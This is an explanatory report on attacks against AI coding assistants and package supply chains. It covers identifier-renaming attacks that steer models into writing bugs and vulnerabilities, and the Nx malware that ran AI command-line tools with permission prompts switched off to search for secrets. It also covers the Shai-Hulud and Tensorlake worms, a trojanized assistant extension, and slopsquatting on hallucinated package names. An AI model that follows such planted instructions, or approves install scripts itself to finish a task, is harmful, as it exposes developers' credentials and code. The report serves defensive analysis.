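In the main experiments, the researchers built their own prompts instead of using any of the commercial assistants. Each prompt contained a Python task and three solved problems from the same collection, and they changed names only in the solved problems. Two of the three collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, consist of short programming exercises. An attack on one of these exercises succeeded if the model had solved it before the renaming but failed at least one test afterwards. In the third, CWEval, an attack succeeded if the code written after the renaming passed every functional test but failed a security test.

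| Model | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval | Average queries per CWEval attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 4,144 |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% | 2,927 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% | 2,984 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% | 3,239 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% | 3,719 |
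| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% | 5,839 |

These are results for the guided search, except for Claude's. Štorek and colleagues give averages of about 84% for bugs and 52% for vulnerabilities.

The vulnerability figures are based on very few tasks. All the models' scores before the attack are multiples of 4%, which would fit a set of 25 tasks. If there were 25, Claude solved 10 securely before the attack and failed 4 of those afterwards, while GPT 4.1 solved 12 securely and then failed 6 of those.

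The flaws were mostly omissions. After a name changed in an unrelated function, GPT 4.1 left out a check for line breaks in text it placed in a web response header, which could let an attacker add their own headers. In another case, GPT 4.1's test for whether an address belonged to example.com would also have accepted attackerswebsiteexample.com. Claude left out the step that makes a username safe to display on a page. A reviewer would have to notice that something was missing from code that otherwise worked.

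Some of the bugs were minor. For example, Claude's function for differentiating polynomials returned `[0]` for a constant. The researchers counted this as a bug, although the derivative of a constant is zero. For almost half of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. Such errors are hard to notice, but many would do little harm.

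The search procedure may also inflate the success rates. It stops at the first insecure answer, so if a model's answers vary by chance, it will sometimes stop at a renaming that had no effect. The researchers used the setting that makes output most repeatable, but they note that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers even then. When they tested Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with more random output, its vulnerability rate rose from 27.7% to 82.5%. They interpret this as greater susceptibility to the attack, but each query also produced a new random answer, and some of those answers would have been insecure without any renaming.

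### How practical is the attack?

The attacker first has to get his edit accepted. Štorek et al. assume he can already commit to the project, which makes him more like a dishonest colleague than someone posting on a forum. In an open-source project, a stranger could propose the same change, but a maintainer would have to approve it.

A reviewer might question many of the new names, such as `configuredtargets`, which replaced `get_welcome_message` in one successful attack. The change to `RAW_QUERIES` would probably pass as tidying up. The researchers call their edits natural because the code before and after scored between 94.7 and 99.7 out of 100 for similarity. This shows that little of the code changed, but not that the new names made sense.

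Predicting the colleague's prompt is harder than making the thousands of queries, which the attacker can do in advance on his own account. In the experiments, the program searched with the same task and context that the researchers then used to judge success. A real attacker has to guess both, and the model may respond differently if the colleague words her request another way or has another file open. The researchers acknowledge that a renaming may not work in every context, though the Copilot attack still worked in another file.

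They nevertheless describe their tests as conservative, because real assistants collect more code and choose it for its relevance. That could strengthen the attack, but more code could also dilute the effect of a single name. They also prompted the model to follow the style of the three solved problems and reuse them where possible, which made changes in those problems more likely to affect its output.

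The two commercial models date from October 2024 and April 2025, and current ones are much more capable. In the two model families tested at different sizes, the larger model was usually more resistant, but that comparison covers only old models. The researchers did not test coding agents. An agent's searches may differ between runs, which would make its context harder to reproduce, but the agent may also read more of the attacker's code.

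### Which defences did the researchers try?

The main defence tested was additional training on examples of the attack, given to three small models that judge whether a piece of C code is defective. After the training, the attack still succeeded 87% to nearly 100% of the time, a reduction of about 10 percentage points at best. But these models only classify code and don't write it, so the test is weak evidence about whether similar training would help a current coding assistant.

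Copilot's filter is the only other defence for which they have direct evidence, though they discuss several more without testing them. An assistant could replace every descriptive name with a neutral one before sending code to the model. This would remove the attacker's means of influence, but also information that models need to write good code, as version B would show if the prices really were in pence. Security scanners can examine the finished code, but they often fail to detect a missing check without a description of what the program should do. Asking developers to approve the context for every request would use up much of the time an assistant saves.

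The researchers think recording provenance is more promising. Version control already holds some of this information for committed edits, but the assistants they examined discarded it when combining everything into a single prompt.

### Do assistants now show what they select?

Štorek and colleagues also surveyed seven assistants: GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine. They routed each product's network traffic through a program that recorded the prompts. All seven automatically added code from the current file, and all except Continue added code from other files in the project. Copilot and Cody also drew on other projects. The researchers reported that none of the seven let users view, limit or log the context it gathered.

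This is no longer true of Copilot in VS Code. Microsoft's *Debug chat interactions* describes a view that shows the instructions, files and tool results sent to the model. Developers can limit Copilot's searches through the exclusion settings, and can save and export session logs. The log panel is still in preview and records sessions only after the developer turns logging on. Microsoft's mid-2026 guide *Debugging agent work* warned that the data disappeared when the editor restarted, but the current documentation describes saved logs of earlier sessions. GitHub offers a similar panel for Copilot in JetBrains editors.

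Cursor now offers some control through `.cursorignore`. Claude Code, which was not in the survey, has a command that shows what is taking up space in the context. Anthropic says Claude Code saves every message and tool result to a file on the developer's computer.

Microsoft presents its views as tools for finding out why an agent behaved unexpectedly. A developer with no reason to be suspicious would probably not open them, and if she did, she would find a setting called `RAW_QUERIES` that didn't look obviously wrong. The logs would be more useful after someone had discovered the vulnerability, because an investigator could see which files the model had received and then use version control to find out who had last changed them.

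## What happens when a package is installed?

Most projects keep installed packages out of their repositories, so version control is little help in showing who changed them. The project stores a list of package names and versions, and a package manager, such as npm for JavaScript or pip for Python, downloads the code on every machine. Security fixes reach the project this way, and so does anything an attacker publishes after taking over the publisher's account.

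### From a name to a folder of code

Suppose a colleague of the developer in the upload example installs a JavaScript edition of imgkind, the invented package that identifies image types. npm works through these steps:

1. It looks up the name in the registry, which returns a record of the published versions and where to download each one.
2. It picks a version, by default the one that the publisher has marked as the latest. It also writes a range into the project's list, such as `^2.4.1`, which allows any later version below 3.0.0.
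3. It repeats the process for every package that imgkind needs, and for every package that those need in turn.
4. It downloads the archives, compares each with a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) from the registry's record, and unpacks them into `node_modules`.
5. It may run install scripts that the packages contain.

The package manager looks up a package by name alone, so a developer who mistypes the name or accepts one that a model invented gets whatever someone has registered under that name.

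Version ranges let a malicious release spread without anyone choosing it. If an attacker takes over imgkind and publishes 2.4.2, the next fresh installation downloads it. A lockfile, which records the exact versions and hashes from an earlier installation, prevents this until somebody updates it. The hash only shows that the download matches the registry's copy, not that the release is harmless, because the registry computes the hash from whatever the publisher uploads.

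Indirect dependencies usually outnumber the packages a developer picks herself. If each of n packages has the same small chance p of being malicious at the moment of installation, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented values of 500 packages and a one in 100,000 chance that each is malicious, the chance of installing at least one malicious package is about 0.5%. This calculation treats the packages as independent, but one stolen account can compromise dozens of them at once. For the same p, this clustering makes a bad installation rarer than the calculated 0.5%, and makes each bad installation more likely to include several malicious packages.

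### Which package managers run code during installation?

Install scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component written in C or downloading a program built for the user's operating system. For sixteen years npm ran them automatically, including those of indirect dependencies, with the permissions of whoever started the installation. On a developer's laptop, those permissions usually cover her files, her access keys and every service she is logged in to.

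This changed with npm 12, which came out on 8 July 2026 according to Stéphane Robert's blog. GitHub, which owns npm, explains in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* that npm no longer runs scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them. The block also covers compilation that npm used to start automatically when a package contained a build file, even if the package declared no script. Corgea, a security company, reports that attackers had been exploiting this step.

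In February, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that dependencies fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even if the developer had turned scripts off. Such a repository could include a settings file that made npm run another program in place of Git. npm 12 also requires approval for sources outside the registry.

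pnpm, another package manager that uses the npm registry, began blocking dependency scripts in January 2025, eighteen months before npm.

pip works differently. It can install a package from a wheel, an archive of finished files that it copies into place, or from a source distribution, which it has to build first. Building runs code written by the package's author. pip uses a wheel if the chosen version has one that suits the machine. But an attacker can publish a new version without any wheel, and pip will normally choose it because it is newer. A developer can tell pip to accept only wheels, though some packages don't offer them.

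| Package manager | Default treatment of code from dependencies | What can still run during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm before version 12 | Runs install scripts and automatic builds | Any dependency's script |
| npm 12 | Blocks both until the project allows them | The project's own scripts and approved packages |
| pnpm since January 2025 | Blocks scripts until the project allows them | The project's own scripts and approved packages |
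| pip | Copies wheels into place, builds source distributions | Build code in source distributions |

The protection from the new defaults depends on which scripts people approve. If an image library doesn't work without its install script, a developer will probably allow the script, and an approval that isn't tied to one version would also cover a later, malicious release. A coding agent that can run commands might itself approve the script to finish its task.

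Socket, which sells package scanning, says that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at installation. But those attackers faced the old defaults, and code can also run when a program imports a package. JFrog describes a campaign that spread from npm to PyPI, where the malicious packages downloaded their main program on import. On 8 June 2026, researchers found the same approach in ensmallen, a Python package for machine learning on graphs. According to StepSecurity, its malicious code ran silently on import, as did the code in a series of related biology packages.

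Blocking install scripts does not stop code that runs when a package is imported. People who install a package deliberately usually import it soon afterwards, and its code then has the same rights that an install script would have had. The block helps most with indirect dependencies that a program never loads, and it gives scanners some time to check a package between download and first use.

### What the package leaves for a model

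The same archive also contains material that an assistant may add to its context weeks later, including source code, documentation and type definitions. A type definition lists a package's functions with their parameters and return values, often with a comment explaining each one. Editors read these files while a developer types, and an assistant that looks up definitions can pass the same comments to its model.

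None of the defaults in the table affects this text, which can change with each release. For example, the advice in imgkind's documentation to call `detect()` before writing a file could change to advice against doing so in the next minor version.

Deleting a malicious package removes its text from future requests, but it doesn't remove any vulnerable code that a model has already written into the project or undo what a script did to the machine.

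### Nx: a script that gave orders to AI tools

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, an open-source build system, on npm. The Japanese technology site @IT explains the attack using a July 2026 analysis by Docker, which makes container software.

The malicious version contained a script that ran as soon as installation finished. It searched the machine for three AI command-line tools that the developer had installed and logged in to (Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q), and started any it found, with permission prompts switched off. It then instructed them in ordinary English to search the home directory for files likely to contain keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, and to write the locations into a text file.

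The malware encoded the files it had collected and used the victim's logged-in GitHub session to upload them to a new public repository in the victim's own account. These repositories had "s1ngularity" in their names, which gave the attack its name. The attackers also used stolen GitHub access tokens to make victims' private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on the infected machine. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 repositories. The count doesn't separate out the secrets that an AI tool had helped to find.

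Earlier malware came with its own program for searching a disk. This malware used a paragraph of English instead, so a scanner looking for suspicious file operations would have had less to detect.

In the Nx attack, the script started the tools itself, so the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request and the attack was not an indirect prompt injection. In the notation of Munir and colleagues, those words were in D, the developer's region of the context, so a model that perfectly ignored instructions in U would still have carried them out. The only protection would have been for the model to refuse the request because of its content.

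Docker's advice never to switch off an agent's permission prompts outside a sandbox is good, but it wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the script switched them off. Docker's recommendation to confine agents to a restricted workspace would have helped more. If the tools existed only inside a container, a script running outside it couldn't have started them. npm 12's defaults would also have blocked the script, unless the project had allowed it.

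### Shai-Hulud: a worm that publishes packages

In September 2025, the month after the Nx attack, a worm called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how it spread. The worm stole a maintainer's publishing token, listed every package the token gave access to, added itself to them and published new versions. Any maintainer who installed one of those versions could spread it further. The worm returned in November and December with code for wiping data.

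The other waves began with a stolen credential, but the one on 11 May 2026 began with a code change proposed to TanStack, which publishes a family of JavaScript libraries. TanStack used GitHub's build servers to run automatic checks on changes that outsiders proposed, and one of these checks could write to a cache that the release process also used. The attackers proposed a change whose code put malicious files in that cache. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged a legitimate change, which started a release. The release process loaded the attackers' files, which extracted a credential from the server's memory and used it to publish to npm.

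The malicious versions therefore came from TanStack's own release process, with valid signed build records. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), each one listed an optional dependency on a package hosted on GitHub, which had its own script. A reviewer who checked only the TanStack package for install scripts would have missed that script.

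SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. The next day, the worm's source code appeared in new GitHub repositories, which makes it harder to tell whether later attacks came from the same people.

Attackers this year compromised some packages that developers install to work with AI. In March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, and PyPI quarantined the project. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links that incident to a campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a security scanner. Mistral AI's development kits were part of the May wave. A larger npm outbreak followed in August, starting with the popular packages Keyv and Cacheable. By 4 August, Endor Labs had verified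 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages, according to its report *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026).

### Eleven minutes of Tensorlake

Tensorlake provides a cloud service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. Developers connect to it through a kit they install from npm. In October, attackers compromised that kit with malware that researchers have linked to the August outbreak.

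The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) dates the first malicious commit to 01:20 UTC on 7 October. The attackers committed to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name. About a day later, the project's release process published version 0.5.144. Researchers detected the malware roughly 11 minutes after publication, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Socket had published a warning in *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) by 02:54 UTC on 8 October.

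The release had a preinstall script, which npm runs before it finishes installing a package. The script started a loader, which started the main program. That program collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of several AI coding tools. It could then publish infected versions of the victim's own packages.

Installing the kit was enough to expose developers, even if they never imported it or ran anything on Tensorlake. The company's isolated environments didn't protect them because they installed the kit outside those environments, on their own laptops and build servers.

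The malware also included a program that kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, the program could run further code from the attackers, which Mishcon de Reya describes as designed to wipe the victim's home directory. Victims therefore had to find and remove the program before revoking the token, which is normally the first step after a theft.

The kit averaged about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in any 11 minutes. This is only a rough guide to how many people the release reached, because the package remained available for some time after detection and automated mirrors and scanners account for part of any package's downloads. npm 12 had been out for three months, so the kit's preinstall script should also have failed for anyone using the new defaults. It could still have run for developers on older versions of npm, those who had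 approved the kit's scripts, and those using another package manager that ran them.

### The assistant is a package too

A coding assistant often arrives as an extension, a package that adds features to an editor. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, which makes the editor of the same name. The altered versions were available for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected, and Anthropic did not develop the malicious version.

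Early reports disagreed about where the extension came from. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said the copy it analysed came from Open VSX, an open marketplace that several editors use. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, the security company Phorion, which discovered the backdoor, corrected its own report on 31 October to name Cursor's marketplace. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reported that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft nobody had breached Anthropic's systems. The evidence now points to Cursor's marketplace alone, though it is unclear why OpenSourceMalware attributed its copy to Open VSX.

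Hall (2026), Phorion's chief executive, explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the attacker added code to the beginning of the extension's main file. The code ran automatically, with the editor's permissions, as soon as the editor loaded that file, so a ban on install scripts would not have stopped it.

The code tried to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, the standard system for logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login, then tried to switch on the computer's SSH service and open a connection the attacker could use to get back in. It also set itself to run whenever the computer started, so uninstalling the extension wasn't enough to remove it.

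Mistakes in the code limited the damage. On a Mac, it checked whether remote login was off, but the check requires administrator rights and returned an error. Because the error message didn't contain the word "Off", the code treated remote login as already on and never tried to enable it. On Windows, it relied on a command shell that a standard installation doesn't include.

At most 5,000 people received the extension, and the attacker could probably log in to far fewer of their machines, since Cursor says he could not have logged in to most of the affected Macs and Windows computers. But the code still sent him information about each computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that it sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs read from the system) that looked like credentials. He could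 tell from these names which machines were worth returning to.

Checking the publisher would not have helped, because the listing was the real one. According to *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), a Russian news report, the attacker used access to Cursor's marketplace to publish under Anthropic's verified name. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such packages, so there may be no person to check them.

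Someone who controls an assistant's extension could also, in principle, read or change what it sends to the model. OpenSourceMalware found no sign of that here. Apart from the added code, the extension was the same as the normal version.

### Do packages contain text aimed at models?

The Nx attack is the clearest documented case of a package containing text written for a model, but an install script passed that text directly to AI tools rather than leaving it in a README for an assistant to find.

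Other packages have changed the files that control coding tools. Akamai reports that the May version of Shai-Hulud added automatic tasks to VS Code and hooks to Claude Code, which are commands that the program runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Both the tasks and the hooks remained after the victim uninstalled the package. The Tensorlake malware also wrote settings files for the two tools into any repository it could reach, so that it would run again when someone opened the project. A colleague who had never installed Tensorlake could therefore run the malware after downloading the latest changes.

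Claude Code hooks are defined in settings files, not in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which a model reads as guidance. Claude Code runs a hook's command whether or not the model would have agreed to it, so training a model to resist planted instructions gives no protection against a malicious hook.

| Case | What the package supplied | How it took effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | A request in English | AI tools received it as the user's own | Docker's analysis of the script |
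| Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks | The tools ran commands | Reports from Akamai and other security companies |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Settings files for the same tools, written into other projects | The tools ran commands | StepSecurity's analysis, quoted by The Hacker News |

There is much less evidence of attackers using a package's comments, documentation or type definitions to steer a coding assistant. In August, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted Amazon's warning that attackers were "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". That might refer to coding assistants, but it could equally describe attackers testing their malware against AI-based scanners.

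Attackers have had little reason to rely on such text. An install script gave them immediate access to a machine, while a misleading comment would at best have influenced some code later. That may change as more package managers block install scripts, although code that runs on import remains an easier option. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because package scanners mainly look for malicious code and most of them would not flag a false sentence in a README.

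## How can a model's own suggestion bring in a malicious package?

In the attacks on Nx, TanStack and Tensorlake, developers installed a genuine package after someone had tampered with it. An attacker can also publish his own package and wait for language models to recommend it. This can work because models sometimes name packages that don't exist, an error called package hallucination. Registering a malicious package under one of these invented names is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who coined it in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelt package names.

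A model writes a package name as it writes everything else, one probable token after another, without checking the registry. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `google-protobuf`. PyPI has no package with that name, but the name resembles `google.protobuf`, which programs use to import a real package.

An attacker can easily register a package name that a model has invented. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's uploads. The attacker first has to find out which names models invent, but Churilov's search, which covered five models and about 200,000 answers, cost only around $1,160.

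### One name, from prompt to installation

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool that developers install with `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept suggesting `pip install huggingface-cli` instead, which uses a made-up package name.

At first, following this advice would have done a developer no harm, because pip would have found no such package and stopped with an error. Once somebody registers the name, the same command installs that person's package, and the developer no longer gets the error that would have shown the model was wrong.

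Lanyado himself registered an empty package under the name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Aikido's *slopsquatting ai package hallucination attacks* describes them as authentic. As with Tensorlake, the figure counts downloads rather than people. Alibaba had also copied the invented command into the README of a public repository, where it could mislead people who had never asked a model.

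A coding agent may carry out all these steps without human approval. If nobody has registered the package name, the installation fails with an error and the agent can try something else. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the agent has no obvious reason to stop. It will probably then run the program it has written, which imports the package containing the attacker's code.

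In January 2026, Aikido's researcher Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, an invented npm package name that seems to combine two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces the name to a single commit of AI-written skill files, which are instructions that agents load for particular tasks. No human had reviewed the files. The name had spread through copying to 237 repositories, and agents were still trying to install the package every day. Those agents were following written instructions, so the case doesn't show how often an agent would invent a name and install it unprompted, and none of the studies below measured that.

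### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were to packages that did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different made-up package names.

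Slopsquatting depends on models repeating the same invented package names, because the attacker has to register a name before the victim asks the question. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), 43% of the invented names appeared consistently when the same prompts were repeated. TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* cites a looser measure, that 58% appeared more than once in ten runs. But different models mostly invented different names. Churilov notes that 81% of the names in the 2024 study each came from only one of the 16 models.

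### Five newer models

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. The prompts were 20,163 questions from Stack Overflow and 19,806 written by a language model, split equally between Python and JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once.

In November, he checked the names against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so that a name registered after the answer still counted as invented.

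| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
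| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of answers containing one, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Churilov had set it to minimal reasoning effort to save money.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap of 2024 has closed, at least for this model. All five models did worse on Python than on JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov tentatively attributes this to the more varied naming conventions of Python packages, which give a model more ways to invent a plausible but wrong name.

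The commercial models have hardly improved. Their 2024 average was 5.2%, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, was at 3.59%. The comparison may make the newer models look better than they are, because Churilov removed some false positives that the 2024 figures probably still include. His earlier method, which was closer to the 2024 one, gives rates of 4.6% to 6.1% on the same answers.

Stronger models have come out since, and these five had no tools for looking up packages. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so some of the five may have been trained on them, which Churilov expects would lower the rates.

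### When the import name is not the package name

Most of those false positives were correct Python code. A Python package and the module inside it can have different names. To use the image-processing library OpenCV, a developer runs the first of these lines in a terminal and writes the second in her program:

```
pip install opencv-python
import cv2
```

A checker that looks up the import name `cv2` on PyPI finds no package and records a hallucination, even though the code is correct.

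The first three versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake. The fourth version uses a table of about 1,157 common import names and drops a name from its count if it appeared only in import statements and belongs to a real package. A name that appeared in an install command still counts, because `pip install cv2` would fetch whatever somebody had registered as `cv2`.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 invented mentions, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names. Most of the others were packages that already existed when the model named them, or strings that no registry would accept. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The new rates could still be too high, because the table lacks rarer import names, or too low, because Churilov didn't search requirements files or some other kinds of install command.

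Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, describe a related error. Some evaluations count modules such as `os` and `math` as hallucinations because PyPI doesn't list them, but they come with Python. In their tests, this error raised the measured hallucination rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for the same error and found none of these built-in modules among the names his study counted as invented.

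### The 104 names that all five models invent

The correction also shortened the list of package names that every model in the study invented, from the 127 Churilov had reported to 104. Of these, 88 are for Python and 16 are for npm. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363), so an attacker could match many of those mentions by registering only a few names.

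Each of the 104 names is still rare, appearing an average of 26 times in almost 200,000 answers. An attacker would want a name that models give in reply to a common question.

He also couldn't register all of them. Four of the npm names are in the Ember project's namespace. When Churilov sent his earlier, longer list to the registries' defenders, PyPI's security team replied that its rules left 41 of the names open to registration, and Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names available.

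Churilov suggests that models share these errors because they learned from the same tutorials and posts, some of which use informal names for packages. If so, one company's extra training would not remove such a name from its competitors' answers.

### Why the choice of prompt matters so much

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied models that developers can run on their own machines. They wrote 300 one-line Python requests by hand and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B. If their detector flagged a package in the answer, they gave the model one more try. It still failed on 0–10% of requests in routine categories and 40–73% in categories designed to bait it, for example by naming a dubious package or asking for "the newest and most capable library".

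Some of those failures were probably correct code. Half of the flagged names exist on PyPI, and Raj and Sahu describe them as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. But `pil`, which received 36 of these 90 flags, is also the import name for the popular package Pillow, apart from capitalization. `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` are import names too, and the six together account for 54 of the 90 flags. Flagging `pip install pil` would be justified, but flagging an import statement would repeat the `cv2` mistake.

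Hillah and colleagues separated realistic requests from baited ones more cleanly. They gave six models 189 realistic tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses mainstream Python libraries, and 100 baited requests involving obscure or invented libraries. One baited request asked for clustering with "a library called pyzenith". After matching import names such as `cv2` to their packages, they found no invented packages in the 1,134 answers to the realistic requests. Of the 600 answers to the baited requests, 244 (41%) contained an invented package.

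Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested in both this study and Churilov's, where 4.09% of its package mentions were invented. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model has encountered the names of mainstream libraries many times in training, but for an unusual task it may have little more than a naming pattern to go on. In Churilov's study, too, the prompts written by a language model produced more inventions (about 5% of mentions) than the Stack Overflow questions (2–3%). If the answers were independent, zero in 1,134 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

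The baited requests measure whether a model goes along with a false package name supplied by the user, not whether it invents one. Going along is still dangerous if the name comes from an attacker. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows how an attacker can use a malicious skill file to steer an agent towards a package name of his choice. Retrieved documentation could do the same.

The rate of fictitious packages among those a developer installs on a model's advice may therefore differ from 5%, and it is probably far lower for everyday work with popular libraries.

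### Can a tool check the name?

The simplest check is to look up each suggested package in the registry. This catches unregistered names, but they do no immediate harm because the installation would fail anyway. Once an attacker has registered a name, the package passes the check. A lookup is still worth doing before a name goes into a README or a skill file, where it could remain until somebody registers it.

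Registries can act earlier than developers. They receive a request each time someone tries to install a missing package, and *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* suggests that these failed lookups could reveal which names are at risk. A registry could then reserve those names.

If a package with the suggested name already exists, a tool can examine its metadata, such as its age, author and number of maintainers. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, but two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supplied 82% of its signal. A handwritten rule using two features worked equally well. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, so this sort of check is best at catching careless attackers.

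Hillah and colleagues give a probability instead of a verdict. One of their rules flags packages that are less than 180 days old and name no author. They had no data on how often such packages are malicious, so they started from a guess of 30% and gave it the weight of ten past cases. The estimate then changes as people investigate the flagged packages:

chance that a flagged package is bad = (3 + confirmed cases) / (10 + confirmed cases + false alarms)

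After 20 false alarms and no confirmed case, the estimated probability that a flagged package is malicious would fall to 10%. In the experiment, the metadata rules flagged two packages that had passed a registry lookup, pyzenith and chartcraft. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either is malicious, and both may be legitimate young projects. A tool that blocked only packages with a probability above 50% would have allowed both, since theirs was 30%.

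### Limiting the model to known names

PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, prevents the model from writing an unlisted name in the first place. A program follows the model's output and does nothing until it reaches a `pip install` command. From there, it permits only tokens that could still lead to a name on a list of real packages. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(v) is the model's original probability for token v, the new probability is

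p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, if v is in A

p′(v) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the list contained only `imgkind` and `imgtools`. After `img`, the model could write `kind` or `tools` but not `type`.

Liu and colleagues used PyPI's list of 706,618 names and tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Invented names fell to zero for all five because the program rules out every name that would count as a hallucination. Answers took 7–28% longer, but scores on the HumanEval programming exercises stayed the same. Fine-tuning on examples without invented packages cut DeepSeek-Coder's hallucination rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but it also lowered the model's HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

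The system has the same weakness as a registry lookup, because a list taken from PyPI also includes any malicious packages registered there. An older or hand-checked list would exclude newly registered malicious packages, but also new packages that a developer might legitimately need. The restriction can also make an error less obvious, because a model that would have written `imgtype` must instead recommend `imgkind` or `imgtools`, even if neither does the job.

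PackMonitor needs control over how the model chooses tokens, so someone who only receives a provider's finished answers can't add it. Liu and colleagues tested it only on install commands in chat answers and left requirements files and coding agents to later work.

### Seven defences compared

Djire and colleagues compared seven defences that leave the model's training unchanged. They used eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and asked for package recommendations in four languages. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable token. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times. Retrieval adds information about five packages from the registry to the prompt. The table gives the average share of recommended packages that did not exist, calculated from their results for each model:

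| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four | All four, baited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% | 73.2% |
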